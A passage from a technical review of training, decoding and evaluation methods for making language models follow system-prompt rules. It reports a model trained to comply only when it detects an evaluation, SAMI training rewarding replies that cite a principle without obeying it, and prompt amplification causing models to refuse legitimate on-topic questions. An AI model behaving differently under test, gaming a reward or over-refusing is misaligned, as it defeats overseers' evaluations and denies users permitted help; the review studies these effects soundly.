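Responses in the dialogue experiment grew longer with training, and GPT-4 tends to rate longer responses higher. Fränken and colleagues therefore split the comparisons by whether the trained model's response was longer than the base model's, and averaged the win rates of the two groups. The dialogue figures in the table include this correction. Without it, the win rates against the base model were higher in the later rounds. The win rates for summaries are not corrected because brevity was one of the principles for summaries.

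A judge might also prefer the trained model because it writes better in general. Govande (2024) tested this in *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings*, using Llama 3.1 8B on a mix of tasks including coding, mathematics and role-play. Govande compared SAMI with direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse responses. When GPT-4 was given the principles, it preferred SAMI's responses to DPO's 57.5% of the time. When it judged overall quality without them, the win rates were between 49% and 51%. This is good evidence that SAMI's small advantage was specific to the principles.

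The base model's responses gave too weak a signal, so Govande used responses from the instruction-tuned version. Fränken and colleagues likewise note that SAMI needs at least a weak initial connection between principles and behaviour.

Govande's second experiment shows a drawback of training on mutual information. Govande used SAMI to train Mistral 7B on two principles, thinking step by step and writing in LaTeX, a typesetting language. SAMI raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 1.1 percentage points, while simply training on the step-by-step responses raised it by 3.2. Govande suggests that SAMI gave the two principles equal weight, although only step-by-step reasoning helps solve the problems. A developer who trained on mutual information could have the same problem with a system prompt that has one vital rule and several cosmetic ones.

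### Revealing a principle without obeying it

SAMI rewards any response that reveals which constitution the model received, including one that repeats the constitution. If the shop's assistant began every reply by quoting its language rule and then continued in German, the mutual information between the rule (English or French) and the reply would be 0.693 nats, the maximum, but compliance would be zero.

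Sample responses in the paper by Fränken and colleagues suggest that the training led to some responses that repeated or cited the constitution. Under a constitution that called for "detailed and insightful" responses, the trained model introduced its pumpkin pie recipe as "a detailed and insightful recipe", but the recipe was about as detailed as the base model's. Another response declined to suggest illegal pranks "as per the constitution" and then offered five alternatives, the last of which repeated the first word for word. Such phrases could also influence the judge, because a response described as insightful may seem closer to a principle that calls for insight.

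Other samples show a real change in behaviour. When asked how to pick a lock, the base model gave instructions, while the trained model refused and recommended a locksmith. No study seems to have measured how much of SAMI's gain in mutual information comes from repeating the principles and how much from following them. One could test this by deleting references to the principles from the responses before judging them, or by using principles that a program can check the responses against.

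A response also reveals the principle when the model consistently does the opposite, as with the model that always replies in the next language on the list. If two constitutions make opposite demands, compliance of 60% and compliance of 40% both give 0.020 nats, and training could raise that value by pushing compliance towards either 100% or zero. Training on the model's own responses tends to strengthen whatever connection already exists between principle and response. SAMI is therefore a reasonable way to reinforce principles that a model already tends to follow, but if the model tends to reverse a rule, SAMI could make it do so more often.

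The objective can also reward useless text. Fränken and colleagues report that training for too long can make the model produce "gibberish", which is why they used so few updates.

Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *ENIGMA*, added a SAMI-style objective to reinforcement learning on a model with about a billion parameters. They took the principles from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation's editorial policies. They present their mutual-information bound as a proxy for adherence to principles, but their main results are gains of 6.9 points on GPQA, a test of science knowledge, and 12.1 points on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Neither test measures whether responses follow the editorial policies. The relative gain reported for GPQA implies a final score of about 20.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so some of the improvement may come from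 the model giving more answers in the required format.

Newer work directly rewards responses judged to follow the prompt's principles. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to draft a response, criticize it against the principles in the prompt, and revise it. During training, a language model compared the revision with the draft, and the draft with the original model's response. On principles not used in training, the resulting models beat ordinary system prompting in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. They also committed serious violations less often, which an average win rate could hide.

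These win rates aren't comparable with SAMI's because the models, principles and baselines differ. Under this method, a response that merely reveals its principle earns no reward unless the judge rates it as following that principle. If the judge is reliable, this reward is a better training target than mutual information for developers who want compliance.

### Amplifying a system prompt during decoding

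A prompt's influence can also be increased without training. At each token, the software runs the model twice, once with the system prompt and once with a reference prompt, and exaggerates the difference. If $z_s$ and $z_0$ are a token's scores in the two conditions, the new score is

$$z_s+\alpha\,(z_s-z_0)$$

With $\alpha=0$ the model behaves normally. In terms of probabilities, each token gets a weight of $p_s^{1+\alpha}/p_0^{\alpha}$, and the software rescales the weights to add up to 1. *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) traces this form to Context-Aware Decoding, a 2024 method by Shi and colleagues. At any one position, a larger $\alpha$ always increases the KL divergence from the reference distribution, unless the two prompts give identical probabilities. Whether it also increases compliance depends on which way the rule shifted the probabilities. The table takes a reply that either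 obeys or breaks a rule, depending on one token:

| Compliance under the reference prompt | Compliance with the rule, $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 60% | 69.2% | 77.1% |
| 50% | 10% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 90% | 81.0% | 66.9% |

In the last row, the model follows the rule 90% of the time, but amplification still lowers compliance because the rule's wording made the model slightly less likely to comply than it was without the rule.

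Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, applied the formula to system prompts in five open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The reference was a default prompt such as "You are a helpful assistant". One benchmark, IFEval, checks instructions about format and length by program. In another, the system prompt restricts the assistant to one subject, such as medicine, and tells it to refuse other questions. These are averages of the results for the five models:

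| $\alpha$ | Format and length instructions obeyed | On-topic questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 82.4% | 43.7% |
| 1 | 73.0% | 67.7% | 64.0% |
| 2 | 67.5% | 55.6% | 76.3% |

Moderate amplification helped with format and length, but at $\alpha=2$ four of the five models did worse than with no amplification. The average gain at $\alpha=1$ is 3.1 points, although the paper's text gives 5.2, and more than half of it comes from Llama 3.1 8B. The gain also depended on wording, ranging from 1.2 to 11.6 points for Qwen 2.5 7B across five versions of the same instructions.

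The refusal results are weaker than they look because acceptance of on-topic questions fell in all five models. The paper's text incorrectly describes it as stable or rising. In Llama 3.1 8B, acceptance dropped from 98.9% to 43.9% at $\alpha=2$. Amplification strengthened a general tendency to refuse along with the rule about which questions to refuse.

Dong and colleagues reduced this problem by contrasting the restriction with a different reference prompt, which described an overly helpful assistant that answers every question. At $\alpha=3$, Llama 3.1 8B accepted 96.2% of on-topic questions and refused 62.8% of off-topic ones, up from 17.9% without amplification. But four of the five models became less likely to refuse off-topic questions designed to trick them into answering. *PromptCD* (2026) similarly contrasts a prompt that encourages a behaviour with one that discourages it. For questions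 about a passage, *Accept or Repair* (2026) describes versions of the method that contrast the full prompt with one that has no passage, an unrelated passage or the opposite instruction. As with KL divergence, the choice of reference determines which effect the method amplifies.

Amplification can also damage a model in ways that look like compliance with the prompt. When Dong and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 14B to imitate a weak student, its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 91% to 11% at $\alpha=2$. Accuracy also fell from 92.5% to 75.5% when the prompt described a strong student, so the first drop wasn't entirely due to better imitation. For models that process images, *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) cites an analysis by Yin and colleagues, who argue that reported gains from a related method on one hallucination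 benchmark are misleading.

Very unlikely tokens can also cause errors. Suppose a stray token has a probability of 0.1% with the system prompt and 0.0001% without it, while the sensible next token has a probability of 90% either way. With $\alpha=1$, the stray token's weight is 1 and the sensible token's is 0.9, so the model would probably write nonsense. Mu and colleagues prevent this by excluding any token less than a tenth as probable as the most likely one.

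With that safeguard, Mu and colleagues tested the same formula on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using the conversation without its system prompt as the reference. The share of test cases in which the model followed all the format and length instructions in its system prompt rose from 66.6% to 77.2% at $\alpha=0.9$, and it improved at every setting from 0.1 to 1.0. Resistance to distracting examples of other tasks rose from 63.3% to as much as 78.8%. But a version of the model they had already trained to follow system prompts gained little. Its score on format and length instructions rose from 84.0% to at most 85.1%, which is within the margin of error.

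Mu and colleagues also tried a reference prompt that kept the task description and removed only the rules, so that the method amplified the rules' own influence. On a benchmark in which users try to make the model break its rules, the pass rate was 62.3% without amplification and at most 64.0% with either this reference or the one without a system prompt. This may be because the formula multiplies the shift a rule already causes, so it has little effect when a user's message has cancelled nearly all of that shift.

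## Predicting rule-following: probability measures against behavioural tests

Developers usually test a system prompt by counting how many sampled replies obey each rule. A probability measure is worth adding if it predicts violations that this test would miss, or predicts the same violations using fewer resources. Its value therefore depends on how good the behavioural tests are.

### Scoring replies by program or by judge

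A program can check whether a reply follows a rule about the surface of its text, such as a word limit or a ban on certain words. These checks take little compute and are repeatable, but a reply can pass them without serving the rule's purpose. For example, a reply that repeats one sentence forty times can pass a rule asking for at least 400 words. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extended the IFEval benchmark into a harder test, IFEval++, and they acknowledge that neither version assesses whether the reply carries out the user's task.

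Checking a rule such as "never promise a refund" requires reading the reply for its meaning, because a promise can be worded in many ways. Researchers usually have another language model judge the replies. Mu and colleagues wrote a separate judging prompt for each of their 14 test system prompts, highlighting the relevant rules, and GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with their own on 94% of 134 replies.

That accuracy is enough to compare models that fail often, but too low for rules that models rarely break. Suppose a judge mislabels 6% of the replies that follow a rule and 6% of those that break it. The measured violation rate would be 6.9% when the true rate is 1%, and 6.1% when the true rate is 0.1%, so a tenfold difference almost disappears. Reading every flagged reply by hand would remove the false alarms but would not find the missed violations.

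Compliance scores also depend on the judge. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, extracted 1,003 candidate rules from eleven public documents, including OpenAI's *Model Spec* and financial regulations. They wrote four test queries for each of 397 rules, then had judges from three companies score many of the same stored replies. One model's compliance score, on a 0-to-1 scale, differed by as much as 0.216 between judges, but the ranking of the models barely changed. GPT-4o's violation rate on the strictest rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* was 35.0% under the main judge, and 22.5% and 42.5% under the other two. A developer could use this test to choose between models, but the violation rates vary too much between judges to be relied on.

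The rate also depends on whether replies or rules are counted. In the complete results, GPT-4o broke those strict rules in 36.2% of replies, but it broke 70.7% of the rules at least once across four queries. Rhodes and Singer also left out replies in which a model declined to engage, which could raise a model's score for refusing. When they counted all of those replies as violations, scores on the *Model Spec* fell by only 1.3 to 2.9 points for the three models they checked.

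### What a single test prompt misses

A model may obey a rule in one wording but break it in another. IFEval++ expands each of IFEval's 541 tests into a group of ten prompts: the original, three that rephrase it, three that add a compatible requirement, and three that change a detail such as the word limit or the task. A model gets credit only if it passes all ten. GPT-5 had the best score of the 46 models tested, but its score fell from 95.9% on the original prompts to 78.4% on the groups. The score of the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, fell from 58.0% to 22.2%.

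Part of this fall is expected, because passing ten tests is harder than passing one. A model that passed each prompt independently 95.9% of the time would pass all ten in 66% of groups. GPT-5 passed more groups than that, which suggests that its failures cluster in certain groups. The ranking also changed. Gemma 3 27B came 17th among the open models on the original prompts and seventh on the groups, so accuracy on one wording is an imperfect guide to reliability across wordings.

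IFEval++ puts its requirements in the user's message. When Mu and colleagues moved IFEval's requirements into the system prompt, they found that a model's ability to follow them didn't always carry over. They also found that pass rates fell as they added rules to one prompt, which testing rules one at a time would not show. Each of those rules required specific text in the reply to a preset user message, so a simple program could check the replies.

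A pass or a fail can also have the wrong cause. A model may fail because it can't do the underlying task, or pass because the rule asks for something it would have done anyway. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, separated competence from obedience by giving models the same question under two instructions. The ordinary instruction asked for the right answer. The conflicting one asked for a wrong option, the opposite sentiment or twice the correct number. Their failure rate is

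$$\mathrm{IFFR} = P(\text{right answer under the conflicting instruction} \mid \text{right answer under the ordinary one})$$

Because the rate counts only questions that the model can answer, a high value means the model often ignored the instruction. In the Qwen3.5 family, the rate on a set of school science questions fell from 79.75% for the 0.8-billion-parameter model to 0.53% for the 27-billion-parameter model. On one set of arithmetic problems, however, the largest model solved 97% of the problems but ignored the doubling instruction more often than the 9-billion-parameter model did.

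The measure misses some failures. If the right answer is 12 and the model is told to double it, a reply of 20 is neither the original answer nor the requested 24, yet it doesn't count as a failure. On a question with four options, a model told to choose a wrong one would "obey" 75% of the time by guessing at random.

A model may also follow a rule when a user asks politely but break it when the user pushes. Rhodes and Singer wrote four queries for each rule, ranging from a direct request to an adversarial one. GPT-4o's compliance score was 0.213 lower on the adversarial queries than on the direct ones, while two Claude models scored about the same on both. An average over all four queries would hide this difference. The rules came from published policies, so the results are indirect evidence about rules in a developer's own system prompt.

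Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that if a model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested, no finite number of queries can distinguish a model that always complies from one that complies only when it detects a test. To show that such a model is possible, Santos-Grueiro trained a version of Llama 3.2 3B that complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but not when the prompt only implied one. Because this model was trained to behave this way, it doesn't show how common the behaviour is in deployed models.

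Token probabilities from the same test prompts would not solve this problem either. The proof concerns models with identical output distributions during the test, so even measuring those distributions exactly couldn't distinguish the models. The paper suggests looking for evidence beyond inputs and outputs, such as signals inside the model.

### Perplexity, stated confidence and probes

Researchers have tested several less compute-intensive signals that might predict whether a model will follow an instruction. They usually report the AUROC, the probability that a random case where the model followed the instruction gets a better score than a random case where it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

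In the IFEval++ experiment, Dong and colleagues compared three signals on 1,200 prompts per model, half of which the model had followed. All three are available before the model writes its reply. The first was the perplexity of the prompt,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1\ldots x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $x_1 \ldots x_n$ are the prompt's tokens. A low value means that the model finds the prompt's wording predictable. The second was the model's stated confidence that it would follow the prompt, from 0 to 9. The third was a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations at the last token of the prompt. Dong and colleagues trained it on 200 followed and 200 unfollowed prompts.

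| Signal | AUROC, Qwen3-8B | AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt perplexity | 0.497 | 0.529 |
| Stated confidence | 0.549 | 0.518 |
| Internal probe | 0.757 | 0.759 |

With this many prompts, a useless signal would usually score between about 0.47 and 0.53 by chance. Perplexity is within that range for both models. Stated confidence is slightly above it for one model, but the difference is too small to be useful. The paper attributes this result to overconfidence.

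The probe is clearly better than chance, but an AUROC of 0.76 is modest for practical use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of cases, and the probe's scores form bell curves of equal width for cases where the model follows the rule and cases where it breaks it. Flagging the tenth of prompts that the probe ranks as riskiest would then catch about 35% of the violations, and about 82% of the flags would be false alarms.

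The figure may also be somewhat too high because Dong and colleagues reported the layer that worked best on the same 1,200 prompts. They trained the probe on separate prompts but don't report keeping all ten versions of a test on the same side of the split, so the probe may have learned from near-copies of the prompts it later ranked.

A probe can also score well just by detecting which rule applies. If two rules come up equally often, and one is broken in 50% of cases and the other in 5%, a predictor based only on which rule is in the prompt has an AUROC of 0.78 across all cases, similar to the probe's. Within either rule it does no better than chance, and for a new rule it has no basis for predicting whether the rule will be broken.

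*Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2024) found a pattern that fits this explanation. A probe that read the model's activations at the first token reached AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.88 on new tasks with familiar types of instruction. On types absent from its training data, which is the situation a developer faces after writing an unusual rule, it reached only 0.50 to 0.56.

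Signals from the reply predict rule-following no better than prompt perplexity does. Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, tested standard uncertainty measures on IFEval. The AUROCs were 0.43 to 0.48 for perplexity, 0.44 to 0.50 for average token entropy and 0.50 to 0.53 for stated confidence. They warn that reply length can distort such results. For example, if long replies have lower average entropy and are more likely to exceed a word limit, low entropy would look like a sign of failure. On a more controlled version of the benchmark, internal signals helped somewhat but remained inadequate for harder cases.

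Reasoning before the answer also makes probing harder. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used activations from before generation to predict whether models would solve a problem. When GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a nonlinear one 0.76. The study predicted task success, not rule-following, but a linear probe for rule-following might also lose accuracy when a model reasons at length.

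### Output entropy as a predictor

Entropy has given better results for safety refusals. Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SAFETY INSTINCTS*, made 1,000 attempts to trick each of four models into giving harmful answers, and compared the average entropy per token of refusals and harmful replies. The last column converts the reported effect sizes into approximate AUROCs, assuming bell curves of equal width:

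| Model | Refusals | Harmful replies | Gap | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 0.684 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 0.490 | 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 0.502 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 0.365 | 0.72 |

Refusals had lower entropy in all four models, but a single threshold wouldn't work for all of them. The smaller Qwen model's refusals had nearly as much entropy as the larger one's harmful replies.

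Shen and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that models "know" when to refuse, but much of it may have a simpler explanation. Safety training teaches models a few stock phrases for refusing, which are predictable whatever the reason for using them. The relationship could be reversed for many system-prompt rules. If the shop told its assistant to answer in rhyme, for example, an obedient reply would probably have higher entropy than an ordinary one.

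The paper also reports training the models to prefer their own low-entropy replies. After this training, Llama 3.1 8B's success rate at resisting attacks rose from 84.3% to 99.1%, which supports the link between certainty and refusal in that model. The training prompts came from a safety dataset, where the most confident reply was usually a refusal. If a model were confident in a reply that broke a rule, the same reward would reinforce that reply.

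In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) tested whether entropy can predict answer quality more generally. They computed several statistics of the entropy over each reply, trained a classifier on replies with known scores, and averaged its predictions over groups of replies. After they trained it on two sets of science and mathematics problems, the estimated accuracies on eight other sets correlated with the true ones at 0.90 or more for eight of nine models.

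On real conversations, the estimates tracked a judge model's scores for only four of the nine models, with a highest correlation of 0.91. Success on the science problems did not guarantee success on conversations, so a developer would have to check the method on the specific model and kind of conversation before trusting it.

Individual statistics were even less stable. For GPT-OSS-20B, the perplexity of the reply had an AUROC for detecting wrong answers of 0.76 on olympiad problems, 0.41 on another mathematics benchmark and 0.33 on school problems. On the last two, more confident replies were more often wrong. Entropy summed over the whole reply did much better, at 0.79 to 0.91. Reply length may explain part of this advantage, because the sum grows with every token and wrong solutions may run longer.

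In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's *Entropy Sentinel*, how well the method estimated a group's accuracy was almost unrelated to how well it ranked individual replies, since errors on single replies tend to cancel in an average. A signal that can't identify which reply breaks a rule might therefore still show which rules, or which kinds of query, have high violation rates. The experiments measured answer quality, so this remains untested for rules.

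None of the signals discussed so far measures the divergence that a rule causes, because none compares the output with and without the rule. Their results therefore don't show whether the divergence would predict rule-following, even though probes did better than perplexity. The closest evidence is from Du and colleagues. In 59% of open topics and 34% of yes–no topics, their persuasion scores were significantly higher for contexts that changed the answer.

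### Violations too rare to sample

Behavioural tests are weakest when a violation is rare but serious. If the shop's assistant promises a refund in one reply out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 replies has a 9.5% chance of showing even one violation. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 replies. If a test of 1,000 replies finds no violations, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean up to about 3,000 unwanted promises a month if the assistant sends a million replies.

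Token probabilities can reveal such a risk without a violation ever occurring. Suppose a customer asks for a guaranteed refund, and the reply starts with either "Yes" or "No". If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.01%, one pass through the model shows the risk exactly. For a rule against certain words, the same idea extends to the whole reply. Let $h_n$ be the total probability, at position $n$, of the tokens that would complete a violation. Then

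$$P(\text{violation}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n \le \tau} h_n\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the position of the first violation, or the end of the reply if there is none. The researcher samples replies, adds up these probabilities and averages the totals. This replaces a rare yes-or-no event with a small number that every reply provides, much as the Rao–Blackwellized estimator does for KL divergence.

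How much this helps depends on how the risk is spread across queries. In each row of the table, one reply in 10,000 breaks the rule on average, and the researcher tests 1,000 randomly chosen queries once each. The third column assumes that the first token determines whether the reply breaks the rule and that the researcher can read that token's probability.

| Source of the risk | Chance that the replies include a violation | Chance that the token probabilities show the risk |
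|---|---|---|
| Every query has a 0.01% risk | 9.5% | 100% |
| 1 query in 100 has a 1% risk | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 1 query in 1,000 has a 10% risk | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 query in 10,000 always fails | 9.5% | 9.5% |

Token probabilities are very useful when many queries each carry a small risk of breaking a rule, but they can't reveal a failure on a query that the test doesn't include, even if the model fails on it every time. To find such failures, the developer needs better queries, such as the adversarial ones that behavioural testers write.

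The same limit applies within a reply. If an assistant promises refunds only after it has started to discuss a broken product, and it rarely discusses one, the probabilities in other replies may not indicate that it will make such promises. Hidden reasoning adds a similar problem, since the decision may come long before the token that expresses it.

The method also requires a list of the tokens that would break the rule. This list is easy to write for banned words and for replies that begin with "Yes" or "No". It is harder for a rule against promising refunds, because a promise can be worded as "we'll make this right" or "you won't be out of pocket", and no single token marks it. For such rules, the researcher has to judge complete replies, which reintroduces judging errors.

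Sampling settings matter more for rare tokens than for common ones. When a reply depends on a choice between two tokens, a violation with a probability of one in 10,000 at temperature 1 has a probability of about one in 100 million at temperature 0.5. Top-$p$ sampling with a threshold of 0.95 would remove it. The researcher therefore has to measure the probabilities under the settings customers will use.

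KL divergence is less suitable for predicting rule-following than the probability of a violation, because in the usual direction it barely changes once violations are rare. The reverse direction is more sensitive, but it requires a reference condition in which violations are reasonably common.

Forecasting a violation rate in deployment from a smaller test requires an assumption about queries that the test didn't include. Suppose the logarithm of the risk follows a bell curve across queries, the typical query has a risk of one in 10 million, and one standard deviation corresponds to a tenfold change in risk. The average rate is then about 1.4 violations per million replies. If one standard deviation corresponds to a 32-fold change instead, the average is about 36 per million, roughly 25 times as high. Most of that average comes from the riskiest queries, which a test of 1,000 queries might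 easily miss. A forecast should therefore include its range of error and be checked against a much larger sample of replies.

### The design of a fair comparison

A fair comparison would ask whether the divergence that a rule causes improves predictions of later violations when the researcher already has a small behavioural sample. It could work as follows:

1. Write system prompts that contain a few hundred rules in total, most of them checkable by a program, and include rules that overlap or conflict.
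2. Divide the user queries into two sets, and keep all versions of a query in the same set.
3. On the first set, sample perhaps 20 replies per rule, count the violations and estimate the divergence from the prompt without the rule. Estimate the divergence for a neutral sentence of similar length as well.
4. On the second set, sample enough replies to measure each rule's violation rate precisely.
5. Fit one model that predicts those rates from the behavioural counts alone and another that also uses the divergence. Compare their errors on rules that neither model has seen.

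Each rule is one data point, so the number of rules determines how large a correlation must be to be distinguishable from zero. At the 5% level, the threshold is 0.44 with 20 rules and 0.14 with 200.

Both methods also need the same computing budget, because a divergence that matches the behavioural test only by using more computing time would have no practical advantage. The budget has to include the judge, the neutral sentences and the passes that score replies under the reference prompt. If scoring a reply takes a fifth as long as writing it, sampling 100 replies and estimating one divergence from them would take as long as writing 120 replies for a behavioural test.

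For rules that a model often breaks, probability measures will find it hard to improve on a small behavioural sample. A sample of 20 replies gives an estimate of a 10% violation rate with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish it from a 50% rate. Probability measures could help more with rules that have passed every test so far. A rule that the model breaks 3% of the time has a 54% chance of passing 20 tests in a row, and one that it breaks 0.3% of the time has a 94% chance. If both rules pass, their behavioural results are identical, but their token probabilities might differ.

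The comparison should also include the probability of a violation, calculated from token probabilities where possible. This requires the same access to the model as the divergence, but it needs no reference condition and distinguishes obedience from disobedience. If it predicts later violations as well as the divergence does, a developer has no reason to compute the divergence for this purpose. In theory, the divergence is somewhat informative, because by Pinsker's inequality it limits how much a rule can change the probability of compliance, but it doesn't show whether that probability rises or falls.

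No study described here meets these conditions, and none seems to have compared the divergence caused by system-prompt rules with a behavioural test as predictors of later violations. The IFEval++ experiment is one of the closest, because it compared several signals on the same prompts and used a program to check whether the model obeyed. But it put the requirements in user messages, didn't measure divergence and left out the most obvious behavioural baseline, whether the model followed the other nine versions of the same prompt. If failures cluster in certain groups, as GPT-5's results suggest, that baseline could be hard to beat.

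Dong and colleagues got better results by checking replies than by predicting failures. They sampled several replies to each prompt and counted the prompt as passed if a program found at least one that met the requirements. With three samples per prompt, Qwen3-4B scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B, the best open model in the main test, did with one. A developer whose rules can be checked by a program could also sample several replies in deployment and send only one that passes. For those rules, predicting failures in advance would be useful mainly for saving computing time.
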